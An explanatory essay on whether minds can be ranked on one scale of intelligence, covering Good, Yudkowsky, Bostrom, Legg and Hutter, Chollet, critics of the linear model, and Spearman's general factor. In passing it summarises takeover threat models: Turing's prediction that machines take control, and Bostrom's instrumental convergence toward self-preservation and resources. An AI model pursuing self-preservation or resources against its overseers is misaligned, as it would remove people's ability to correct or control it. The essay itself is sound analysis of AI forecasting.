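# Is intelligence a single scale? General intelligence, capability and forecasts of dangerous AI

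## What does it mean to rank minds on one scale of intelligence?

The linear model of intelligence is the view that every mind has a place, at least roughly, on one scale from less to more intelligent. In the model, a mouse ranks low, a chimpanzee higher and a human higher still, while an artificial intelligence (AI) system moves up as its developers improve it. "Mind" here means any system that uses information to pursue goals, whether or not it has experiences. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the model but describe it as a common assumption in discussions of AI progress. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, argue that researchers mostly don't state whether they think intelligence is one thing or many, but that their view still affects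 how they interpret the same test results and which risks they worry about.

In many forecasts of dangerous AI, AI moves up the scale of intelligence at some rate, passes the human level around some date, and becomes a threat somewhere above that level. Such a forecast depends on several assumptions about the scale, and the classic statements of the idea do not all rely on the same ones.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

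The expectation that machines would overtake human thought is about as old as the electronic computer. Muehlhauser's timeline of early arguments, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), quotes Alan Turing predicting in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control. The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on early computer designs, described how this could happen. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, usually cited by its copyright year, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Its successors could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence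 far behind.

We can apply Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine without a full scale of intelligence, because a machine that beats every person at every intellectual activity ranks above them however we weigh chess against poetry. This relation is called dominance, which means that one system is at least as good as another on every task and better on some. An intelligence explosion also requires each new machine to be better than the last at designing machines, and the improvements must not shrink so fast that the process stalls.

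Good was ambivalent about the danger. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Its well-known paragraph ends by calling the machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* includes this condition when quoting the passage, but many quotations leave it out.

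### The line from mouse to Einstein

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drew the best-known picture of the scale in his essay *My Childhood Role Model*. He wrote that people deal socially only with other people, so they imagine a line with the "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other. His own line places a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein near the left end, with the two humans close together, and extends far to the right of Einstein.

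Yudkowsky bases the spacing on anatomy. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and perhaps differ in some minor genetic ways. He considers the "brain-design-distance" between them tiny compared with the distance from the village idiot to a chimpanzee. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at the 2006 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, and told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be "way off on the right". The two men agreed on the order but disagreed about the distances. They may also have disagreed about what distance on the line means, since Yudkowsky meant similarity of design and Hofstadter may have been thinking of achievement.

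The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up this picture in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to Brundage's review of the book, *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), Bostrom follows Yudkowsky in suggesting that the village idiot is probably closer to Einstein than Einstein is to a superintelligence. In a 2015 talk excerpted in Haas's *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (2015), Bostrom described AI moving along the scale. It starts at zero, reaches the mouse after many years of hard work, the chimpanzee after many more, then the village idiot, and "a few moments later" it is past the physicist Ed Witten. He compared AI's progress to a train that does not stop at "Humanville Station".

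The prediction that AI will pass quickly through the human range assumes that a short distance on the line is also quick for AI developers to cross, which the drawing does not show. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* agrees that human brains are very similar, but rejects the inference that the human range is therefore narrow and AI will cross it quickly. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) discusses one reason to doubt the inference. Breaking a random part often makes a machine worse, but adding a random part does not make it better, so the spread of ability among humans may reveal little about how hard it is to improve on a human-level system. The essay still finds it puzzling that the gap between a mouse and an average person looks far larger than the gap between an average person and Einstein.

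### From narrow AI to superintelligence

A second version of the scale ranks stages of AI instead of animals. Narrow AI performs a fixed set of tasks in a limited domain. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is usually described as roughly human-level across a wide range of domains. Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms people in nearly every field of thought that matters.

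Chilson and Schwitzgebel trace the sequence through Bostrom's book and the writings of the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil expected narrow AI to become steadily broader as developers combined methods and widened their applications. Bostrom wrote in 2014 that the best AI system was far below the human baseline "on any reasonable metric of general intellectual ability". He then described it matching one human, later all of humanity combined, and finally going far beyond that.

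Narrow AI systems sit below humans on this line even when they outperform people at a task. The chess computer Deep Blue beat the human world champion, and a pocket calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic, but each can do only one thing, while a person can do thousands. A system's position therefore depends on both how well it performs and how many things it can do, and whoever draws the line has to decide how much of one makes up for a lack of the other.

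The term "human-level" is similarly imprecise. If intelligence lies on one line, a system that goes from below humans to above them must at some point match humans overall. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that it need not match them in every skill. It could be far better than humans at some skills and far worse at others, and still be equal to them overall.

### What a curve of intelligence over time assumes

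Forecasters often draw the linear model as a graph, with time on the horizontal axis and intelligence on the vertical axis. "Linear" refers to the ranking of minds, not the speed of growth, so a graph of an intelligence explosion still fits the model. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel note, intelligence cannot grow exponentially unless it already has an order along the vertical axis. Anyone who draws the curve has therefore assumed that order and cannot then offer the curve as evidence for it.

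Most such curves depend on the distances between minds as well as their order. The *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) illustrates AI progress with an invented scale, and warns that real IQ does not work this way. Rats score 10, chimpanzees 30, the village idiot 60, the average human 100 and Einstein 200. If an AI system gains 10 points a year, it needs three years to get from chimpanzee to village idiot and fourteen more to reach Einstein. If the village idiot instead scores 190 and the average human 195, the first stretch takes sixteen years and the second takes one. Only the second set of numbers fits Bostrom's train comparison, although both sets rank the five minds in the same order.

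An ordinal scale gives only the order, so it cannot distinguish between these two versions. An interval scale could, because equal steps on it represent equal differences. A forecaster needs only the order to say that AI is improving, but needs an interval scale to say that improvement is speeding up, and an interval scale with a true zero to say that intelligence has doubled.

Theoretical work on the intelligence explosion relies on these stronger scales. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, quotes the philosopher David Chalmers's "proportionality thesis" that an increase of δ in a system's intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Both increases have to be measured in the same units. Bostrom's formula, as Brundage reports it, makes the growth rate of intelligence depend on optimization power (the effort that goes into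 improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (the difficulty of improving it). A growth rate also needs units.

Yudkowsky compares self-improvement to a nuclear pile, in which each neutron gives rise to an average of k further neutrons. The reaction dies away if k is below one and grows if k is above one. Self-improving AI might likewise fizzle, grow at about the pace of an economy, or explode, depending on how much new intelligence each gain in intelligence produces. Physicists can count neutrons, but nobody has a comparable count for intelligence, and Yudkowsky grants that his three scenarios lie on a spectrum that compresses several dimensions that may be independent. *Superintelligence 5*, from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, raises the same difficulty. A person sped up tenfold would find a fact on the internet ten times faster, and ten people searching together would find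 it only a bit faster than one, but it is not obvious what it would mean to multiply the quality of someone's intelligence by ten.

### Working definitions

People arguing about the scale often mix up what a system can do, what it tends to do and what it is in a position to bring about. The following terms distinguish the three.

- **General intelligence** is the ability to learn and to achieve many kinds of goals in many environments; whether it is one ability is a matter of dispute.
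- A **capability** is what a system can do on a stated kind of task under stated conditions.
- A **capability profile** is the list of a system's levels on separate kinds of task, and it is uneven when some are far above and others far below a comparison such as a typical adult.
- A **propensity** is what a system tends to do when it has the capability and the opportunity.
- **Power** is the ability to change the world as one wants, which also depends on resources, access, authority and the resistance of others.
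- A **benchmark** is a fixed set of test tasks on which researchers score AI systems.
- An **ordinal scale** gives only the order of the things on it, while on an **interval scale** equal steps also mean equal differences.

### Five claims in one picture

A forecast that AI will become dangerous as it climbs the scale usually combines five claims.

1. *Systems have an order.* Of any two systems, one is more intelligent than the other or they tie, and the comparisons never run in a circle.
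2. *The steps have sizes.* It makes sense to say that one gap is larger than another, as Yudkowsky and Hofstadter both did.
3. *One underlying ability produces the order.* The economist Robin Hanson, whom Brundage quotes, denies this: "intelligence" is a name for being better at many mental tasks through many good mental modules, so there is no one place to improve it.
4. *The trend will continue.* Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter that quotes Good's paragraph near its start, predicts that automated researchers could fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less and take AI from human-level to "vastly superhuman".
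5. *Danger depends on position.* The higher a system stands, the greater the threat it poses.

None of these guarantees the next. For example, a developer might release systems A, B and C a year apart, and testers might try each one on programming, translation and chess.

Suppose first that judges compare systems A, B and C in pairs, and that C beats B and B beats A on every test. The order is clear, but the judges recorded only who won, so nobody can tell whether the step from A to B was as large as the step from B to C.

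Now suppose the testers agree to count every solved problem as one unit. A solves 100, B 200 and C 300, so the steps between them now have a size, 100 problems each. But the developer achieved this by adding a separate translation program to B and a separate chess program to C, so the gains are real but don't come from a single ability.

Suppose instead that one ability does underlie the scores on all three tests. The developer trains one model each year, with more data each time, and the three scores rise together, again to totals of 100, 200 and 300. If the third model used up the remaining data, the fourth may score only 310. The third claim would be true, but a straight line through the first three totals would still wrongly forecast 400.

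Finally, suppose the trend holds and system D scores 400 on schedule. D answers mathematics questions for two researchers on a computer with no outside connection. A, the weakest of the four, controls the valves of a city's water supply and follows anyone's instructions. A is more dangerous than D because of its access and how it tends to use that access.

Bostrom's case for danger rests on goals and power as well as intelligence, so he does not hold the fifth claim in this bare form. His orthogonality thesis, as Brundage describes it, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a mind as able as Einstein's could in principle want only to count blades of grass. The link to danger comes from a second thesis, instrumental convergence, which is that agents with very different goals are likely to find some of the same things useful, including self-preservation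 and resources. Bostrom adds that a single AI project might get far enough ahead of the rest to achieve its goals on a global scale.

The later claims also do not always depend on the earlier ones. Oldenburg and colleagues observe that even if one best algorithm for intelligence existed, systems would not necessarily fall into a linear ranking, since different systems might be optimal under different resource constraints. A forecaster can project one capability, such as breaking into computer networks, without ranking whole minds. If that capability is enough to cause serious harm, the harm could occur before anyone settles whether the system is more intelligent than a chimpanzee.

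## Can intelligence be defined so that every system has a place on one scale?

### The weighting problem

Two systems are much harder to rank when each is better at some tasks than when one is better at all of them. Suppose testers score two AI systems from 0 to 100 on three kinds of task. System A scores 90, 90 and 20, and system B scores 60, 60 and 70. If the testers weight the three kinds equally, A comes first with an average of 66.7 to B's 63.3. If they think the third kind matters more and use weights of 25, 25 and 50 per cent, B comes first by 65 to 55. B comes first whenever the third kind carries more than 37.5 per cent of the weight, and the testers can't tell from the scores alone whether it should.

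The testers can also reverse the order while keeping equal weights. They might decide that the third kind of task is really two. If A scores 20 on both and B scores 70 on both, B leads by an average of 65 to 55 over the four kinds. Or they might multiply the three original scores together and take the cube root, so that a serious weakness counts for more than it does in an average. B then leads by 63.2 to 54.5.

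Anyone who wants a single number has to sort tasks into kinds, weight the kinds and choose a formula for combining the results. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that no set of choices is uniquely right. They say that a "Model X" might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but there will always be a "Model Y" that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

A third system, C, scores 95, 95 and 75. It beats A and B on every kind of task, so it comes first under any weights. This relation is called dominance, and Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine is based on it. Dominance gives only a partial order, because it ranks C above both A and B but doesn't rank A and B against each other. In the linear model, A must also be above B, below it or level with it.

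A purpose can determine the weights. A translation agency choosing between A and B would have good reason to weight translation heavily, but its ranking would only measure how useful each system is to the agency. To rank systems by intelligence itself, we need weights that don't depend on what anyone wants the systems for.

### Weights chosen by simplicity

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter looked for such weights in the theory of computation. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they compared psychologists' definitions of intelligence and identified what they took to be the common core, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed this definition as a formula.

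In their setup, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head. If they are heavily biased, a good learner notices the bias after some rounds and changes its guess. Because the reward defines the goal, the same setup covers chess, a maze or an exam.

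The formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- **π** (pi) is the agent, meaning a rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- **μ** (mu) is one environment.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
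- **K(μ)** is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on one fixed general-purpose computer, called the reference machine.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight of that environment.
- **Υ** (upsilon) is the result, the agent's universal intelligence.

An agent's intelligence can be defined as a weighted total of its success in every environment that a computer could simulate. An environment's weight halves with each extra bit in the shortest program that simulates it. An environment that needs 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of less than one millionth.

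Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. In an intelligence test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. A more complicated rule also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 next, but we would think less of someone who chose it. An agent never knows for certain which environment it is in, so Legg and Hutter want a measure that on average rewards agents for preferring simple explanations. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a motivation for the formula.

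The formula gives sensible results in easy cases. The chess computer Deep Blue earns a high reward in the environment that represents chess, but that environment has a small weight, and Deep Blue does badly almost everywhere else. A very basic learning program would score higher, even if it only recorded how much reward followed each action after each observation and usually repeated the best action. AIXI, a theoretical agent, gets the highest score. It considers every computable environment it might be in, weights each by simplicity and always picks the action with the highest expected reward.

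Legg and Hutter's measure gives every agent a number, which they list as an advantage because it allows direct comparisons on a single scale. But nobody can calculate the numbers exactly, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as only asymptotically computable, which makes it hard to build a practical test from it. Legg and Hutter also did not know where people would come on their scale, which someone would need to know to forecast when AI will pass the human level. They suggested that people might not score much higher than some machine learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from human senses.

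### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. A task that takes one line in one programming language may take fifty in another. This matters little for measuring complexity, because either machine can run the other's programs with a translator program, which adds at most a fixed number of bits to their length.

Those bits are in the exponent of the intelligence formula, so if the translator is 20 bits long, switching machines can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the reference machine can change which of two agents ranks higher, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple.

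Leike and Hutter (2015) later showed how bad the problem can get in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They start with AIXI, which has the highest possible score under one reference machine, and look at its first action. They then define an environment in which that action brings zero reward forever and any other first action brings the maximum reward forever. They choose the weights so that this environment carries, say, 99 per cent of the total. AIXI now scores at most 0.01, and every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99.

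A related construction can favour any agent that a computer can run. It uses a reference machine that gives nearly all the weight to an environment that penalises every departure from that agent's behaviour. Even an agent that does nothing can then come as close as we like to the top score. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

They themselves call these rigged machines unnatural, and their proofs give no reason to think that a sensible choice of machine would rank an idle agent above a capable one. But it is hard to say what makes a choice sensible. They describe Markus Müller's attempt to identify the most natural machines by how easily machines simulate one another, which failed because the calculation has no stable solution. Another idea is to accept only machines that need a short translator to and from some trusted machine, but then someone has to choose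 the trusted machine. Legg and Hutter had hoped to avoid choosing weights by hand, but choosing a machine is a less visible way of making the same decision.

### Efficiency instead of skill

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) against measuring intelligence by performance, because developers can make a system skilled at any task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. We can infer that a person who plays chess well is good at learning, because nobody is born knowing chess, but a chess program's skill may come from the intelligence of its programmers.

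Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. The measure covers a stated range of tasks and accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the new situations differ from that experience. Suppose two systems, P and Q, start with the same knowledge of a new board game. P reaches a score of 80 after ten practice games, and Q reaches 90 after ten million. Q is the better player, but P is more intelligent in Chollet's sense because it learned more efficiently.

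His formal version separates the learner from what it produces. A program that trains neural networks to play games is the "intelligent system", and the finished network that plays one game is only a "skill program". On this view, a strong result from the network is evidence about the training program only if we also know what went into the training.

Universal intelligence gives higher scores to agents that learn fast, because slow learners miss out on reward, but it makes no deduction for knowledge built in beforehand. Leike and Hutter observe that an agent could do well just by storing a long enough table of what AIXI would do in its first steps. Chollet's definition would count the table as prior knowledge, so the agent would get little credit for using it.

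The two sides also disagree about computing power. Legg and Hutter leave it out of their definition because we don't normally judge intelligence relative to the resources it uses. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they say, we would not call it more intelligent just for having a smaller brain. Chollet says a measure could also take into account efficiency in computation, time and energy.

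Chollet rejects the search for a single absolute scale and does not claim that his definition is the one true one. He thinks that a measure of intelligence has to specify its range of tasks, and that the tasks people care about are the only range we can currently assess meaningfully. His own benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, therefore consists of puzzles that should require only the basic knowledge all people share, such as how objects behave and how to count small numbers. A tester who chose a different range could get a different ranking. To compare systems that start with different built-in knowledge, testers would also need to agree how much practice that knowledge is worth.

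### The case against a single scale

The failure of one formula does not prove that a better one is impossible. But some critics think that intelligence is not a single quantity, and that the search for a formula to measure it is therefore misguided.

Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, compares the scale of intelligence to the old idea of a ladder of evolution, with fish on a low rung and humans at the top. Every species alive today has been evolving for equally long, so biologists draw a branching tree instead. Kelly says there is no scientific evidence for ranking animals such as an octopus, a parrot, a cat and a blue whale by intelligence. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

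Kelly also argues from engineering that nothing can be the best in every respect, because improving one feature means giving up something elsewhere. A mind that does everything will therefore lose to specialists at each thing. He points out that machines as a group outdo people at running, lifting and precise cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. He expects the same of artificial minds.

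The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on, classes chatbots such as ChatGPT as "savant systems". These systems are far better than people at some things, far worse at others, and too broad to count as narrow AI, unlike a chess program. On a strict definition, AGI has to be indistinguishable from a normal human on ordinary cognitive tasks. Schneider notes that even if developers fixed all of a chatbot's weaknesses, they would have to "dumb down" its strengths before it met this definition. So an AI system could become superhuman without ever being humanlike.

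Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this "strange intelligence", in contrast to the "familiar intelligence" of typical people. The strangeness can appear within a single skill. Image classifiers correctly label a huge range of pictures, but researchers can make them fail by altering a picture in ways no person would notice. Experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite, found that classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. Critics had earlier taken the failures as proof that the classifiers understood nothing. People have blind spots too, such as optical illusions, and nobody concludes from these that people lack general intelligence.

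Chilson and Schwitzgebel define general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, but they reject adding up performance across goals and environments. They argue that any list of these would be arbitrary, and that our usual lists favour what people are good at. A person moved to the deep sea would fail at nearly everything. It would be unfair for a dolphin to call that person unintelligent, just as it would be unfair for us to call a language model unintelligent after leaving its server in a desert without power. They also doubt that the items on such a list belong in one total. Recognising objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but it is unclear why it should be counted together with solving word puzzles.

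They admit that a single measurable ability underlying performance in many areas would partly answer their objections. Whether such an ability exists has to be settled by evidence, separately for people and for AI systems. Their argument is also weaker when different skills tend to rise together. If one system scores 30 on everything and another scores 60, the second ranks higher under both Model X and Model Y. The choice of weights can change the ranking only when each system is better than the other at something, as with A and B, so the damage to the linear model depends on how often real systems differ in this way.

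### The case for specialists

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) go further in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, arguing that AI developers should stop aiming at generality. They argue that human intelligence is itself specialised. In their view, evolution made us good at what our ancestors needed, such as walking and recognising faces, and we mistake this for generality because we can't perceive what we are missing. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who is perhaps the greatest human chess player ever but is bad at chess compared with an ordinary chess program. They conclude that people in general are bad at chess, and that Carlsen is good only compared with other people.

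Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that a brain is general because it could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI researcher Yann LeCun, reply that people have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

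They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as the goal. A system has it if it can learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They measure it by how quickly the system learns. Like Chollet, they care more about learning than about existing skill, but they reject his view that human intelligence should be the yardstick.

Goldfeder and colleagues base their case for specialists partly on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which they take to mean that no single learning algorithm works best for every problem. They also argue that a system with finite energy does better when it uses that energy on a few tasks rather than many, so the same AI should not fold both proteins and laundry. This is a more precise version of Kelly's engineering argument, and it has the same limits. The theorem covers every possible problem, including countless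 problems nobody will ever want solved. Within a smaller set of tasks that have a lot in common, learning one can help with the next, as Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge. They also compare a general AI with a specialist AI that has similar resources, but a general AI might lose to the best specialist program at every task and still beat every person at all of them.

Their proposal also requires weighting the tasks. One system may learn languages quickly and laboratory work slowly, while another does the reverse, so ranking them by speed depends on how much each task counts. Goldfeder and colleagues include tasks outside human ability only if they have "utility", and leave others to define it.

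### Better at everything

Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, accepted that intelligence may have many dimensions but denied that this makes "smarter than humans" meaningless. His reply to Kelly, *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, uses an example from baseball. A center fielder needs to run, throw, judge pitches and hit with accuracy and power. Every major league center fielder is far better than Felten at each of these, so each is a better center fielder than he is, regardless of how much each skill matters. In the same way, one entity can be more intelligent than another by being superior in every dimension.

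This answers Kelly's claim about meaning, but not his separate prediction that no single AI will beat people at everything. That prediction depends on whether the trade-offs he describes are severe enough. A commenter on Felten's post argued that we know the component skills of playing center field and can measure them fairly objectively, but that it isn't clear we can do the same for intelligence.

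Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also reject the single scale but still warn about dangerous AI. In If Anyone Builds It's *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, they answer no, but add that there are levels AI hasn't reached. They say animal intelligence is not a single quantity, but there is still a clear gap between people and chimpanzees, and a similar gap could open between AI and people. They accept that capabilities can plateau or hit bottlenecks, but see no reason why this should happen close to the human range.

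The comparison with chimpanzees is persuasive, but it isn't a clear case of dominance. Kelly's squirrel remembers acorns better than we do, yet few people would doubt that humans are more intelligent. When we compare ourselves with animals, we seem to disregard tasks that we think don't matter much. If Anyone Builds It cites the Moon landing to support the comparison, but that achievement depended on much more than individual intelligence.

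Both replies suggest that defenders of the idea of superintelligence can give up the claim that all minds have a place on one scale, and claim only that an AI system could come to dominate people. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which covers only the fields that matter, is already close to this.

The limit to fields that matter is essential. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates any other over all computable environments. For any two agents that behave differently at some point, there is an environment that leads them to that point, then rewards the first forever for its choice and gives the second nothing. A superintelligence would therefore do worse than a pocket calculator in some environment, even if only one designed to reward the calculator's behavior.

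So somebody has to list the tasks that count. This is easier than agreeing on weights, because people who disagree about what matters can put everything they care about on one long list. A system that dominates humans on that list also dominates them on any shorter list taken from it.

Whether one system dominates another also depends on how finely the list divides the tasks. System C beat B by 75 to 70 on the third kind of task. If that kind has two halves, C's 75 might be the average of 100 and 50, and B's 70 the average of 70 and 70. B is then better at the second half, so C no longer dominates. Dominance becomes harder to achieve as the list gets longer and finer. Bostrom's definition allows a few exceptions with the words "virtually all", but somebody then has to judge which exceptions are minor, which is still a weighting decision, though a much smaller one.

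The list also needs a human standard. Good's definition compares a machine with the best chess player, the best mathematician and the best novelist all at once, although nobody has ever been all three. Google DeepMind, quoted by Chilson and Schwitzgebel, describes AGI as AI that is at least as capable as humans at *most* cognitive tasks. This standard is much lower, and meeting it is not dominance, because a system could still be far worse than people at the remaining tasks.

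### An endpoint without a distance

Dominance over people, on a stated list and against a stated human standard, is a meaningful endpoint. But a forecast also needs a measure of how far AI is from that endpoint and how fast it is approaching, which dominance doesn't provide.

The distances between the three systems depend on how their scores are weighted. With equal weights, C leads A by 21.7 points and B by 25, so A is closer to C. With weights of 25, 25 and 50 per cent, C leads A by 30 points and B by 20, so B is closer. C is ahead in both cases, but measuring its lead requires choosing weights, which dominance had the advantage of avoiding.

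Suppose that B's scores of 60, 60 and 70 are those of a typical person, and that A is the best AI system available. On a plain average A has passed the human level, by 66.7 to 63.3, but it doesn't dominate because it is 50 points behind on the third kind of task. If its developers raise the first two scores from 90 to 99, its average climbs to 72.7 but it is no closer to dominance. If they instead raise only the third score, from 20 to 71, it dominates. The average rises in both cases, so a forecaster can't tell from a graph of the average which kind of progress is happening.

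A forecaster could still predict a date for dominance by following each kind of task separately and using the latest date. If AI seems likely to pass people at the first kind in two years, the second in three and the third in fifteen, dominance is fifteen years away, assuming AI keeps its lead in the first two. This requires a separate trend for every kind of task on the list, and fast progress on most of them is weak evidence about the last one unless they all depend on the same underlying ability.

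Princeton CITP's post concludes that if machine intelligence remains multidimensional, it will surpass ours gradually, in more and more dimensions. Bostrom's train, by contrast, passes Humanville Station at one moment. In the example, AI would be ahead of people at two kinds of task for twelve years before it dominated them. If AI could do serious harm through either kind, the danger would arrive well before superintelligence. Schneider warns that people who expect to see a humanlike AI first could be caught off guard. So could people who wait for an AI that is better at everything.

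## What does the general factor in human test scores show?

If every mental task depended on a single ability, a forecaster could infer progress on one task from progress on others. Psychologists have looked for such an ability in people for more than a century, mostly by studying correlations between test scores. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly, 0 means that they have no linear relationship, and a negative correlation means that people who do well on one test tend to do badly on the other.

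### Spearman's schoolboys

In *General Intelligence* (1904), the British psychologist Charles Spearman compared the abilities of boys at an English preparatory school. He took their examination rankings in four subjects, adjusted them for age, and added a ranking in music. He also tested how small a difference in pitch each boy could hear. Thirty-three boys completed the pitch test, but the pitch correlations below cover only the 22 who took music lessons, because practice strongly affects performance.

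| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive, with an average of 0.61. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold.

Spearman also noticed a regularity in the sizes of the correlations. If one ability accounts for all of them, the correlation between two tests is the product of each test's correlation with that ability. Classics should then correlate more strongly than English with every other test, and always by the same ratio. In the table the ratio is 1.24 for French, 1.09 for mathematics, 1.22 for pitch and 1.24 for music. Spearman concluded that dissimilar mental activities correlate because they all draw on a "common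 fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". The words in brackets allow for more than one cause. He wanted much more evidence before anyone accepted the result as a general principle.

Some of his stronger claims rest on fragile calculations. After correcting his correlations for measurement error, he concluded that what the sensory tests had in common was the same as what the school subjects had in common. For the preparatory school, one formula gave a correlation of 1.04 between these two common factors, which is impossible because a correlation can't exceed 1. Another formula gave 0.96, and he averaged the two results to get exactly 1.

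Earlier experiments at Columbia University had found an average correlation of only 0.06 between laboratory tests and students' marks. Spearman blamed the testing conditions. The experimenters had given each student 22 tests in 45 minutes while also noting the shape of his nose and ears. He added that university students are a selected group who differ less in ability than schoolchildren do, which lowers correlations. Later research supported him on the basic pattern, known as the positive manifold, in which scores on different mental tests correlate positively. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues call it a robust finding across many kinds of test and many populations, though they reject Spearman's explanation for it.

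### From a table of correlations to one number

Principal component analysis is a standard way to summarise such a table. The analyst first converts each score into the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the group's average on that test, so that every test has a variance of 1. The analyst then finds the weighted sum of these scores that varies most between people, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This sum is the leading component. Dividing its variance by the number of tests gives the share of the total variance that it accounts for.

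The share is easy to calculate when every pair of tests has the same correlation r. For k tests, it is:

share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

For six tests with Spearman's average correlation, the leading component accounts for about 68 per cent of the variance, and a calculation on his full table gives about the same figure. For ten tests that don't correlate at all, it accounts for 10 per cent. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the leading component typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent in human test batteries. For a battery of ten tests, this corresponds to average correlations of roughly 0.33 to 0.56. Psychologists often use factor analysis instead, which also allows for variance specific to a single test. They call the general factor from either method *g*.

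The method takes its weights from the data, but they depend on which tests the analyst includes, so it does not solve the problem of how to weight different tasks. In Spearman's table, music gets about three-quarters of the weight of classics. If the school had added five more language examinations, the leading component would have given more weight to language.

The component also measures only a person's standing in the group. If every boy's score in every subject had doubled, the correlations and each boy's position would be the same. This analysis therefore cannot detect a rise in everyone's ability, although a forecast of AI progress is mainly about changes in level.

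### Broad abilities and prediction

A general factor that accounts for half the variance leaves the other half unexplained. Even Spearman found abilities that some tests shared and others didn't. He compared two Latin tests with two French ones and calculated that what the Latin tests had in common overlapped by only 74 per cent with what the French tests had in common. The remaining 26 per cent was specific to each language.

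The psychologist John Carroll put such findings into a hierarchy in *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993), after reanalysing more than 400 sets of test data. The bottom level contains narrow abilities, such as remembering a string of digits. The middle level contains broad abilities, including fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and crystallised knowledge (using what one has learned). The general factor is at the top because the broad abilities also correlate with each other. *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004) reports wide consensus on this kind of hierarchy.

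Different sets of tests yield much the same general factor, or *g*. Krakauer cites research in which psychologists built different batteries independently, and people's general scores on them correlated at more than 0.95. He also cites evidence that *g* strongly predicts educational attainment, job performance and health. *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* notes that specific abilities improve long-term predictions further. Two people with the same general score may therefore still have quite different prospects.

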